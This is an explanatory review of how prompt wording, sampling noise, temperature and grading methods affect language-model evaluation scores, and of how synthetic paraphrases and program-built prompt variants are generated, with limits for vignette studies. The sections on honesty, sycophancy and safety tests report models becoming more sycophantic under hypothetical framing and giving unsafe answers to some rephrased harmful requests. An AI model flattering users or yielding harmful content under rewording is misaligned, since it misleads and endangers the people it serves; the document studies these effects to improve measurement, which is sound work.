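# Synthetic prompts as a remedy for wording sensitivity in language-model evaluations, and their limits for vignettes

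## Prompt wording, synthetic prompts and vignettes

A language-model evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Evaluators give the model a set of questions or scenarios, score its answers and usually report one number, such as the percentage of correct answers. That number also depends on how the evaluators phrase the questions. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo for a word that lacks a given letter. The model succeeded 81% of the time when the prompt used the words "Create a word that excludes the letter", and 42% of the time when "term" replaced "word". The team chose to show this pair because the gap is large. Still, both wordings are reasonable, and an evaluator who had tried only one would not have known about the other result.

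Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's answers or scores caused by a change of wording that should not matter. One remedy is to test many wordings instead of one. A model can write dozens of paraphrases (rewordings that should keep the meaning and the task unchanged), or a program can assemble them from parts. Prompts made in either way, rather than written by hand, are called synthetic prompts. The evaluator runs them all and averages the scores. The main question here is whether that average is a dependable measure of the construct, the property that the test should measure, such as honesty or moral judgment. A harder question is whether the method also works for vignettes, short scenarios whose details a researcher sets on purpose.

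### The item, the wrapper and the judge's instructions

An item is one test question or scenario. The wrapper is the text around it: the role assigned to the model, the instructions, the answer format, and the order of the options. In the example above, the item is only the letter, and "Create a word that excludes" is part of the wrapper. Mizrahi and colleagues reworded only the wrapper.

Researchers can also change the test items. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) used a model to paraphrase questions from well-known benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. They also added typos and stray characters.

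When no program can check a model's answers, evaluators often have another model, called a judge, grade them, and the judge needs its own instructions. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) reworded only those instructions and kept the replies the same, so only the grades could change. One version of their prompt for grading chatbot replies has the judge assess whether the response is "understandable", while another uses the phrase "clear and easy to comprehend".

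There is no good reason to expect results about one of these texts to hold for the others, though people often quote them as if they did. A new wrapper goes around every item, so it can push the whole score up or down. A reworded item affects only one question, and over a thousand questions the gains and losses may partly cancel. New instructions for the judge change none of the tested model's answers. So the 39-point gap above is weak evidence about paraphrased exam questions, and an unstable judge does not imply an unstable model under test. The equivalence check, which tests whether a generated prompt still asks the same thing as the original, also takes a different form for each text. For an exam question, one can check whether the right answer is still right, but a judge's instructions have no right answer to compare against.

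### Wording variance and run-to-run noise

A model normally picks each next word at random, according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. The same prompt can get different answers on different runs as a result, which is called run-to-run noise. Wording variance is the part of the spread in scores that comes from differences between wordings. The two are easy to confuse in a small experiment.

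Suppose a model answers an item correctly in 80% of runs under wording A and 45% under wording B. If an evaluator runs each wording once, the two results disagree 53% of the time. Most of this disagreement comes from variation between runs, so attributing it all to wording would greatly overstate prompt sensitivity. Two runs of wording A disagree 32% of the time, and two runs of wording B disagree 49.5% of the time, for an average of about 41%. Only the remaining 12 percentage points come from the wording, and they equal the squared difference between the two success rates, (0.80 − 0.45)² ≈ 0.12.

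Evaluators can do this subtraction only if they repeat the same prompt. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they treat their estimate of wording variance as an upper bound that includes some run-to-run noise. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures wording variance and run-to-run noise separately. Each model answered each question ten times under one fixed wording, with a different random seed each time. It also answered each question under 30 wordings (three tones combined with ten persona descriptions) at the least random setting.

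Items differ in difficulty as well, and a full accounting has to include that. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) splits the variance of scores into components that add up. For one model at one setting, a simplified version is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{wording}} + \sigma^2_{\text{item}\times\text{wording}} + \sigma^2_{\text{run}}$$

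The first term is large when some items are harder than others. The wording term captures wordings that raise or lower scores across items, and the item-by-wording term captures wordings that help on some items and hurt on others. Estimating all four terms separately requires a crossed design, in which every wording is used with every item, plus repeated runs. If the easy items all came in wording A and the hard ones in wording B, an evaluator could not separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of wording.

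The split also assumes that the wordings all measure the same construct. *Hidden Measurement Error* therefore requires them to share the task or grading rubric, the benchmark content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning the model may do, and the scoring method. Adding "think step by step" to a prompt changes the amount of reasoning and makes it a different test, so any resulting change in score should not be counted as wording variance.

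### What temperature zero leaves in place

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word). At temperature 1, the model samples from its unadjusted probabilities. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token. Many evaluators set the temperature to 0, hoping to remove the noise.

In practice, some noise remains even at temperature 0. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different completions. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". He traced the cause to server load. A busier server processes requests in larger batches, batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding then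 makes the sums differ slightly. When he made the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

For graders, temperature matters more than a birthplace does. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the rate at which the judge GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict across repeated trials from 13.3% to 2.8%. For GPT-4.1-mini, the rate fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%, and on one question it was still 50% at temperature 0. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that some reasoning models do not accept a temperature setting.

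Perfect repeatability would not remove the wording effect, because the most probable answer to one wording may not be the most probable answer to another. Subasic and colleagues set the temperature to 0.00001 and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.89 across identical prompts and averaged 0.40 across reworded ones. When they repeated identical prompts at temperature 0.7, agreement was 0.39. A judge's answers therefore varied about as much when the same prompt was repeated at an ordinary temperature as when it was reworded at a near-zero one. Running each wording once at 0.7 would not show whether a disagreement came from the wording or from sampling.

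Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove the model's uncertainty either. Suppose the right answer to a true/false item has a probability of 0.55 under one wording and 0.45 under another. Over many runs at temperature 1, the scores differ by ten percentage points. At temperature 0, the model is always right under the first wording and always wrong under the second. Conversely, wordings with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55 give the same score at temperature 0, although the model is nearly certain under one and close to guessing under the other.

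Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates how this rounding affects a whole test. Suppose the probability of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. The variance between items is then 1/12, and a single run at temperature 1 adds run-to-run noise of 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature 0, every item scores either 0 or 1, so the run-to-run noise disappears, but the variance between items rises to 1/4, leaving the total unchanged. An evaluator can reduce the noise at temperature 1 by repeating each question and averaging the scores, but repeating questions at temperature 0 does not reduce the variance. Rounding can also change the average score. If the probabilities vary evenly from 1/3 to 1, it raises the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance, and recommends repeated runs or, where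 the format allows, reading the probabilities directly.

### Vignettes: factors, levels and cells

Social scientists have used vignettes for decades to study how people judge situations. A vignette is a short scenario in which the researcher sets or varies chosen details on purpose and holds the rest fixed. Each detail that varies is a factor, and the values that it takes are its levels. Here is an invented example with two factors, who gives an order and how large the harm is:

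> Dana works at a chemical plant. [A colleague / The plant manager] tells Dana to drain a tank into the river. Dana does so, and [two / two hundred] people downstream fall ill. How wrong was it of Dana to drain the tank, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (extremely)?

Two factors with two levels each make four combinations, and each combination is a cell. The table shows the four cells with made-up ratings.

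| Who gives the order | Two people fall ill | Two hundred people fall ill |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague | 6 | 9 |
| The plant manager | 4 | 8 |

The findings here are differences between cells, not accuracy scores, because no rating is correct or incorrect. The larger harm raises the rating by 3 points when a colleague gives the order and by 4 when the manager does, an average of 3.5. The manager's authority lowers the rating by 2 points when the harm is small and by 1 when it is large, so authority is less of an excuse when the harm is greater. Researchers call this pattern an interaction, and they often build vignettes to find it.

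In the terms used above, the scenario in each cell is an item, and the closing question and its scale are part of the wrapper. A crossed design pairs every wording with every cell. A rewording that raises all four ratings by a point does not change the findings, but one that alters a single cell can create or erase an effect. This is the basic reason vignettes are hard to reword freely.

Real studies are often larger. Steiner, Atzmüller and Su (2016), in *Designing Valid and Reliable Vignette Experiments for Survey Research*, asked Austrians what income would be fair for invented employees. Gender had two levels, and education, experience, industry and parental leave had three each, which makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 162 vignettes. The example above is closer to *Cooperative behavior in the workplace*, a study of moral judgment about drug misuse in a work team. It varied the agent, the deed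 and the consequences at two levels each, and randomly assigned each respondent one of the eight resulting vignettes.

### How multi-prompt evaluation began

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) strengthened concern about wording, although it barely changed the words of the prompts. The team used a program to assemble prompts that differed only in formatting: the separator between a label and its text, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they measured the spread, or the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats. The spread reached 76 percentage points for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta.

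That figure has often been cited, but it is an extreme. With ten randomly chosen formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. Trying more formats can widen a spread but never narrow it, so spreads from studies that tried different numbers of formats are not directly comparable. The effect was not an artifact of badly formatted replies, because Sclar and colleagues counted an answer as right if the correct option had the highest probability among the valid ones. Formatting also affected comparisons between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the much larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under another format about 14% of the time. The researchers recommended that evaluators report a range of scores over plausible formats.

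Mizrahi and colleagues studied wording rather than formatting and proposed multi-prompt evaluation. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write instruction paraphrases, on average more than 200 per task, and checked them by hand. The study covered 6.5 million test instances, 20 models and 39 tasks, but the main analysis used 16 open models, and the four OpenAI models were tested only in a small follow-up. The models' rankings changed with the paraphrase. On one task, T0pp ranked first under one valid instruction and ninth under another.

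Their proposal is to score a model over the whole set of paraphrases, and to choose the formula by purpose. A company that will build one fixed prompt into a product cares about the maximum, since it can search for the best wording and keep it. A developer who wants to describe a model in general should report the average. For a platform with many different uses they suggest a combined score:

$$\text{combined} = \text{maximum} \times \bigl(1 - (\text{maximum} - \text{average})\bigr)$$

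On a task about rhyming words, a 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Falcon had a maximum of 0.74, tied for the best of all models tested, and an average of 0.17. Its combined score is 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32. How good Falcon seems at finding rhymes depends heavily on which of these three numbers one uses. Most later work on synthetic prompts builds on the average, which is the right default for a test meant to describe a model rather than a product.

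The models in both studies (LLaMA-2, Falcon, T0pp and GPT-3.5-Turbo) are several generations behind those in use in late 2026. Romanou and colleagues found that changed wording still reduced the performance of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two commercial models from 2025, but the 76-point figure should not be assumed to apply to them.

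## How much wording changes scores in current models

A prompt's wording can affect a model's score by changing the model's answers, or only by changing whether the scoring program recognises them. Evaluators who average over many wordings assume that the answers changed. The two cases need different fixes, and many of the largest reported effects mix them together.

### Correct answers that the scoring misses

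Suppose a test question is who wrote *Frankenstein*, and the answer key contains the string "Mary Shelley". With the instruction "Reply with a name only", the model writes "Mary Shelley", and a program that compares strings marks the answer correct. With the instruction "Please answer the following question", the model writes "The author is Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley". The program finds no match and marks this answer wrong, although both answers name the right author.

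Over a whole test, such grading errors can look like severe prompt sensitivity. Suppose a model answers 90% of items correctly under both wordings, but under wording B the grading program rejects 40% of its correct answers because of how they are phrased. The model then scores 90% under wording A and 54% under B, and the entire 36-point gap is grading error. Averaging the two scores gives 72%, which is 18 points too low, and adding more wordings like B would lower the average further. Evaluators should therefore fix the grader before adding more wordings.

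Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. They had GPT-4o write 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and answer format but left the questions unchanged. Seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered questions from six benchmarks. The team scored the answers by the customary rules where such rules existed. They also used a judge that was given the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer in meaning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the customary scoring. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points under that scoring, compared with half a point under the judge.

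The customary scoring for multiple-choice tests was log-likelihood scoring, in which the model writes nothing. A program computes how probable each option is as a continuation of the prompt, and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. For an option $a$ made up of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$ after a question $q$, the score is

$$\log P(a \mid q) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

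This number depends on the exact tokens of the option and on how naturally they follow the template. If a template makes the model likely to begin with "The correct answer is", every bare option has a low probability, and incidental formatting details can determine which one scores highest. With a judge, the model instead wrote out its answer, and the judge graded it on meaning. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two changes.

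The table shows how similar the rankings of the same four open models were across templates. Rank agreement is the average Spearman correlation between rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The last column comes from a separate check, in which people graded Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Rank agreement, log-likelihood | Rank agreement, judge | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
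|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

Better scoring reduced the effect of wording everywhere but did not eliminate it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, human grading showed that whether Gemma-2 answered correctly depended on the template for almost half the questions. Its average could stay steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation, which is fair for average scores but much less so for individual answers.

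For a benchmark of mathematics problems, the team tested a program that simplified algebraic expressions before comparing them, instead of a judge. The rankings were as stable with the program as with the judge (0.96 for both).

Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, found the same weakness in log-likelihood scoring by controlling what the models had learned. They trained one model on English documents and another on a Spanish translation of them, and tested each in its own language. With log-likelihood scoring, the English model scored 71.6% on an easier set of ARC questions and the Spanish model 66.3%. The gap disappeared when the models had to write their answers, with scores of 33.1% and 33.2%. Both scores fell because writing an answer that matches the key is harder than picking an option.

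Janeiro and colleagues' remedy is to paraphrase the answer options. The program scores every option, right or wrong, by the most probable of up to six phrasings. They used the maximum rather than the average to test whether a model has learned a fact in any form. An average would also penalise a model if some of the phrasings were unfamiliar to it. The method reduced a false gap between models with the same knowledge from more than two points to less than one. The team saw similar scoring effects in open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

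### Where a judge moves the problem

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua and colleagues gave the judge model the correct answer. When they replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, no model's average on ARC-Challenge changed by more than one percentage point. Many safety tests have no answer key, so the judge has to apply a concept such as "harmful" instead.

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' replies to 400 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same replies under 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies that it labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Some versions differed in approach, for example in whether the judge assessed each claim separately, but changes to surface wording alone moved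 the rate by up to 20 points. For GPT-4.1's replies, the full range was 2 points.

The gap was widest where the concept is least settled. The share of replies labelled harmful moved by almost 40 points for copyright requests, while no version labelled any reply to a harassment request harmful. Model rankings changed less than these rates, though models in the middle still changed places. The average Kendall's tau between rankings was 0.89, where 1 means that two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 that they disagree on every pair. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment shows that the versions of the instructions produce different labels, but not which version is right.

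*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports that for 8 of 13 models, changing the scorer moved the unsafe rate more than changing the set of prompts did. The evidence is borderline (p = 0.05), but the prompt sets came from different benchmarks, so they should differ more than paraphrases of a single set would. An evaluator who writes 50 versions of each request but only one version of the judge's instructions may be averaging over the smaller source of error.

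### When the questions themselves change

Grading errors are a less convincing explanation for a change in scores when only the wording of the question changes. If the answer format and scoring rule stay the same, the grader should misgrade about as many replies after the rewording as before it.

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. Each question appeared in its original wording and in five paraphrases written by GPT-4o mini, with the same options in the same order. The researchers asked for the number of the correct option and took the most probable token as the model's answer. On average, models gave at least two different answers across the six versions for 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

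Scores usually fell when questions were paraphrased. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did better on the original questions than on typical mixtures of paraphrases, five did about the same, and one did worse. The models' rankings barely changed, with Kendall's tau above 0.9 on every benchmark.

Lunardi and colleagues suspect that models score higher on the original wording because they saw these old public benchmarks during training and partly remember them. More models lost points on the older benchmarks, as this explanation predicts, but with only six benchmarks the relationship was not statistically significant. Some paraphrases may also have lost or blurred something the question needed. The team tested the paraphrases' quality only indirectly and left manual checks for later, so it is unclear how much of the drop each explanation accounts for.

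Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested changes of vocabulary and grammar separately in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*. They used a Llama model to produce two versions of each test, one with words replaced by synonyms and one with the same words but rearranged sentences, for example with active clauses made passive. Across 23 models, synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU by an average of 7.7 percentage points and rearrangement by 1.6. The losses were closer on SQuAD, where models find answers in a passage (3.4 and 2.7 points). On AMEGA, a clinical test marked out of 50, they were 1.25 and 0.54 points. The models' rankings barely changed on MMLU (Kendall's tau of 0.98 for synonyms and 0.99 for grammar) and changed more on the other two tests (0.87 to 0.93).

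The 7.7-point figure should be interpreted cautiously because the synonyms damaged some of the questions. In an example that Kostić and colleagues published, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory. The rewriting model changed this to "Ladder of necessities" and "Goal-setting" to "Objective-establishing", although the team had told it to preserve technical terms. A student who knew Maslow's work well could reasonably hesitate over the new version.

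Damage of this sort might also explain why larger models lost more points than smaller ones on MMLU. A small model that never knew the term "hierarchy of needs" could not lose a point on that question when the term disappeared. Kostić and colleagues instead take the result as evidence that larger models are not more robust.

Romanou and colleagues, who had a judge check samples of their reworded questions, found smaller losses from paraphrasing. They used three styles of paraphrase and recorded the worst result for each benchmark. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst-case loss was only 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 for GPT-5. Typos, odd spacing and similar damage to words lowered their scores by 6.5 and 9.3 points. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its losses may be larger than in ordinary use. But step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's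 average loss from word-level damage only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

They also point out that a paraphrase written by a model may be easier for models to read, because it tends towards standard language. If so, generated paraphrases understate how much a model's performance varies with real users' wording.

There is some evidence about what happens inside a model. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the log-probability of the right next token as a function of the model's internal representation $h$ of the prompt. For two prompts with similar representations, the difference in log-probability has an approximate ceiling:

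$$|\Delta \log p| \lesssim \lVert \nabla_h \log p \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

The first factor measures how strongly the output responds to changes in the representation, and the second is the distance between the two prompts' representations. In an image classifier, pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of the network. In the language models, prompts with the same meaning moved further apart from layer to layer, which kept the ceiling high. A high ceiling doesn't by itself cause a large difference, but forcing the two representations to coincide at one layer reduced the sensitivity. Some of the effect therefore arises in the model, before any scoring. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to commercial models.

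### Honesty, sycophancy and refusals

There is less evidence on how wording affects alignment evaluations, which test dispositions such as honesty. In mid-2026, a small team spent five days and about $80 testing 14 models. They used GPT-4o-mini to produce 26 variations of each base prompt, from typos and formatting changes to changes of tone and framing. The prompts came from an honesty test, a test of whether models try to persuade users, and a new test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The team ran each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times.

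The effects were inconsistent. A variation that made one model look worse often did nothing to another, or had the opposite effect in a different test. More capable models were not reliably steadier, and deeper changes to the prompt did not reliably have larger effects. In the sycophancy test, however, almost all the models' scores varied more across rewordings than across repeated runs of the original prompt. This pattern was weaker in the other two tests. One variation, presenting the situation as hypothetical, consistently increased sycophancy. But a hypothetical question is arguably a different question, so this is weak evidence about paraphrases.

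The design could not support a much stronger conclusion. The honesty and persuasion tests had two base prompts each and the sycophancy test had three, so the results cover only seven situations and might not hold in others. Four runs per prompt are also very few, because a model that behaves badly half the time will behave the same way in all four runs one time in eight. And 26 variations, 14 models and three tests make 1,092 comparisons, of which about 55 would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. A larger experiment would be worth running, with many more base prompts added before any more variations.

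*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested whether five models that process both images and text would abandon correct answers under pressure, using four wordings for each kind of pressure. In a statistical model of the more than 7,000 graded replies, the variance was 0.45 between wordings and 1.43 between the five models. Wording mattered, but the variance between models was about three times as large.

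Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, gave five models 370 harmful requests in five forms each. No form was the most dangerous for every model, and most of the reliable changes in the rate of unsafe answers were decreases. But between 5% and 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the standard form and an unsafe one in at least one other form. A developer who wants to know whether any ordinary phrasing draws an unsafe answer should count these cases, because an average can hide them.

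Zhou and colleagues also repeated the standard wording five times and found no new unsafe answers. But they used temperature 0, where a nearly undecided model can still give the same answer each time, so part of the 5–13% may reflect uncertainty already present under the standard wording.

### Wrong conclusions from labelled text

Researchers increasingly use models to label texts and then run statistics on the labels. A small change in the labels can reverse a finding. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They ran each test with human labels and with labels from 18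 models, using five to seven prompts per task. They counted a conclusion as wrong if replacing the human labels with the model's changed whether a difference was statistically significant, or reversed its direction.

About 31% of conclusions were wrong for the most capable models in the study, and about half for the smallest. These rates don't measure prompt sensitivity, because the tasks and models varied as well as the prompts, and a model that mislabels the same sentences under every wording will reach the same wrong conclusion every time. In an analysis of what predicted the errors, task characteristics accounted for 21% of the explained variance, the model's labelling performance for 8%, and prompt choice for less than 1%.

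A typical change of prompt has little effect, but a dishonest researcher could try many combinations of model and prompt and report only the one that gives the desired result. Among the hypotheses for which human labels showed no significant difference, 94% had at least one combination that produced a false significant difference.

*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) measured the effect of wording alone on a labelling task. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labelled 1,000 work tasks as exposed or not exposed to automation. Under three rewordings of the instructions, 84% to 89% of the labels matched the originals. On a finer scale of exposure, at least 96% stayed within one step. Most of the disagreement therefore concerned borderline tasks, so rewording would most affect studies that depend on exactly where the border lies.

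### Which tests still depend on wording

In models from 2026, wording affects scores least when they are averaged over many items with clear alternatives, and most on open-ended tasks, where the prompt also defines what a good answer is.

In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) asked ten models to imagine a creature on an alien planet. Three judges scored the descriptions from 0 to 10 by counting how many of ten biological features differed from those of animals on Earth. The models wrote 30 descriptions for the original prompt and 10 for each of five paraphrases that the researchers wrote by hand. Across the six wordings, the average score ranged from 2.1 to 5.1 for GPT-6 Astra and from 3.8 to 6.6 for Claude Opus 5.5. The correlation between model rankings under two wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97. Only one of the 15 pairs of wordings met the researchers' standard for both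 stable rankings and stable scores.

Grading error is an unlikely cause, because the three judges agreed closely. With ten descriptions per wording, scores vary a good deal from run to run, but one effect is too consistent to be noise. All ten models scored higher, by an average of 2.4 points, when the prompt asked for an "organism" on "a planet other than Earth" instead of a "creature" on "an alien planet". This may be a correct response to a slightly different request rather than prompt sensitivity. A tree or a fungus is an organism, though few people would call it a creature, and neither has legs or a head.

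Wording can also change results on opinion questionnaires. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to a political questionnaire in different languages. With the official wording, one of five models showed a reliable negative shift on the economic scale between Spanish and English. Four of the five did when the questionnaire was reworded by machine translation into German and back.

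Paraphrasing barely changed results in other recent tests. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) presents choices such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Four current models showed no reliable change in what they chose to protect first across 262 paraphrases that two judges had approved. In *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether models misuse stored information about a user, paraphrasing changed the failure rate of Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 36% to 34% and that of Gemini 3 Pro from 68% to 76%. The larger change is a net difference of four samples out of 50.

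Both results concern averages over dozens or hundreds of items, each with a single paraphrase. They do not show that any one item is stable, because a change towards the dog in one scenario can cancel a change towards the painting in another. This may not matter for a benchmark score, but a study that compares a few scenarios has far fewer items over which such changes could cancel.

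## How synthetic prompts are generated

Researchers generate synthetic prompts in four main ways. A model can paraphrase an existing prompt, a program can recombine its parts, or a translation system can translate it into other languages and back. These three methods keep the item and change its wording. In the fourth, a model writes new scenarios from a description of a behaviour, which changes the item itself.

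Consider this prompt, which asks a model to judge a sentence from a film review:

> Classify the sentiment of the review as positive or negative. Answer with one word.
>
> Review: The picture runs a mere 84 minutes, but it's no glance.
>
> Sentiment:

The review sentence is the item, and the rest of the prompt is the wrapper. A program scores the answer by looking for "positive" or "negative", so a rewording has to keep those two words and the reviewer's meaning.

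### Paraphrasing with a model

The researcher sends a model some text with a list of constraints, and the model returns new versions of the text. For the film review, the constraints might be to keep the task, the words "positive" and "negative", and the instruction to answer in one word. One result could be "Is this review positive or negative? Reply with a single word." The researcher can leave the review out of the request so that the model cannot alter it. This is safer than adding a constraint to keep the review unchanged, because models sometimes break constraints, as happened with the technical terms in the Maslow question.

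Lunardi and colleagues protected the answer options of their exam questions by sending the rewriting model only the question. They told it to preserve the meaning, keep the question form and avoid negations. Banning negations makes it harder to reverse a question by accident, but it is awkward for questions that already contain one, such as "Which of these is not a mammal?" The model produced about 265,000 paraphrases and refused to reword 31 of the 53,000 questions, typically because explicit language or similar content triggered its safety mechanisms. That loss hardly matters in a school exam, but in a test made of harmful requests, refusals could remove a large share of the items, and probably the most harmful ones.

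Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, asked for much bigger changes. They took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, creative writing and mathematics, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one twice under each of five strategies. Including the original, this gave 11 versions of each instruction, or 132,000 prompts in total. They told Gemini not to change the task and to keep any examples in the instruction intact, though it could move them. The table shows invented examples of the five strategies applied to the film-review prompt.

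| Strategy | What the rewriting model has to do | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Restructuring | Reorganise the sentences and change most of the wording | "Read the review and say in one word whether it is positive or negative." |
| Irrelevant context | Add several sentences of unrelated background | "Paris held early film screenings in the 1890s. […] Classify the sentiment of the review…" |
| Style shift | Adopt a very different tone, such as that of a legal contract | "The respondent shall designate the review as positive or negative, using one word." |
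| Vagueness | Add hedges and conditions | "Roughly classify the sentiment of the review as positive or negative, if applicable." |
| Noise | Add typos, odd spacing and stray capitals | "clasify teh sentiment of the review as positive or Negative. answer with one word" |

Restructuring and style shifts are paraphrases. Noise and irrelevant context test whether a model copes with messy or distracting input, which is a useful but separate question. The vague version is the most doubtful paraphrase, because "if applicable" loosens the task by allowing the model to answer that the review is neither positive nor negative. Yet when Xie and colleagues compared embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), the vague versions were the closest to the originals. Their average distance was about 0.07, compared with 0.36 for the versions with typos.

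The grading made this worse because a judge compared all 11 answers with the original instruction, so an answer that suited a vague version could still lose points. An evaluator who wants an average over wordings should keep the restructured and restyled versions and report the others separately.

Rewording the item is riskier than rewording the instruction. *SAGE* (2026) gives an example based on an MMLU question about which business structure would let three people raise capital by selling shares to the public. In the restated version, the three people want to attract investors by offering equity shares. The keyed answer is still "Corporation", but the restatement omits "to the public", which was the main reason to rule out a limited liability company. Another variant changes the correct answer to a limited liability partnership, which makes it a new item.

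### Recombining parts with a program

*PromptSuite* (Habba, Dahan and colleagues, 2025) divides a prompt into four parts: the instruction, the format (labels such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:"), any demonstrations (solved examples that come before the item), and the item's content. The user supplies a template and chooses what to vary in each part, and the software returns complete prompts. A language model paraphrases only the instruction. Rules change spacing, capitals and punctuation in any part, and demonstrations can vary in number, order and choice. A model can also add related text to the item, provided the added text does not reveal or change the answer.

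With three instructions and three formats, the film-review prompt has 3 × 3 = 9 versions. Listing the labels as "positive or negative" or "negative or positive" doubles this to 18, and a choice of zero, two or five demonstrations triples it to 54. The review stays the same in all of them. In general, if part $i$ has $n_i$ variants, the number of prompts per item is

$$N = n_1 \times n_2 \times \dots \times n_k$$

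With three variants per part, four parts give 81 prompts and eight parts give 6,561. PromptSuite can therefore sample combinations at random and apply the same sample to the whole dataset. In their experiments, Habba and colleagues used 50 items per dataset and at most 25 versions of each item.

*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv et al.) uses a far larger set of prompts. For each of 7,800 multiple-choice items, it combines 13 phrasings of the instruction, six ways to label the options, seven separators between options, six orders of the options, and either zero or five demonstrations. This makes 13 × 6 × 7 × 6 × 2 = 6,552 prompts per item. The appendix lists seven orders instead of six, which would make 7,644. The larger number is probably right, since 7,644 × 7,800 is about 59.6 million and the paper reports 60 million prompts per model. The public dataset contains over 250 million prompts with answers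 from small open models.

Recombination also repeats a mistake in one component across many prompts. The DOVE team wrote and checked all 13 phrasings by hand, whereas a model writes PromptSuite's paraphrases. In a sample of 100 paraphrases, 96 kept the original meaning, but one of the failures replaced "sentiment" with "emotional tone". The two can differ, since a glowing review of a tragedy has a positive sentiment and perhaps a sad tone. If one of the three film-review instructions had this fault, it would affect 18 of the 54 prompts.

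Some variants seem harmless in a single prompt but can distort scores across a whole test. One of DOVE's answer orders puts the correct option first in every item, and another puts it last. A model that tends to pick the first option would score very high with one order and very low with the other, even though its knowledge is the same. The open model OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, ranged from 1% to 99% across prompts, and these two orders may explain much of that range. Shuffling the options separately for each item would avoid the problem.

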